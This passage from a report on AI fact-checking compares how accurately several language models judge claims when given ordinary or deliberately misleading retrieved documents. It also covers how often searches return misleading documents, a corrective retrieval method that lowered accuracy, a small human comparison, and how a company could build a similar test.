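| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The losses with ordinary retrieval were mostly a few points, and o4-mini's were small enough to be due to chance. Any answer other than "true" or "false" counted as wrong, so some of the losses may come from refusals. Reddit was the only source, and a system that could retrieve official statistics might have benefited from the documents it retrieved.

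The last column needs more caution because Zeng and colleagues selected these documents for their effect on a language model. They classified a document as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The column shows that documents that fool one model tend to fool others, but not how often a search would return such documents. Zeng and colleagues also measured that, and found that retrieving one document returned a misleading one for 21% of claims, while retrieving five did so for 45%.

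CRAG, which grades retrieved passages and searches the web when the grades are low, did not solve the problem. Given documents already matched to each claim, a system built on Llama 2 scored 37% with CRAG, while the same model scored 51% with no documents. Four people also judged 64 of the claims. The two who weren't politics experts did better with the documents than without them, and the two experts stayed accurate, but the sample is too small for a firm comparison with the models.

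A company can build a similar test from its own files, using replaced policies, withdrawn reports and errors that staff have already corrected. The company knows the right answer in each case, and nobody wrote the documents with a particular filter in mind.
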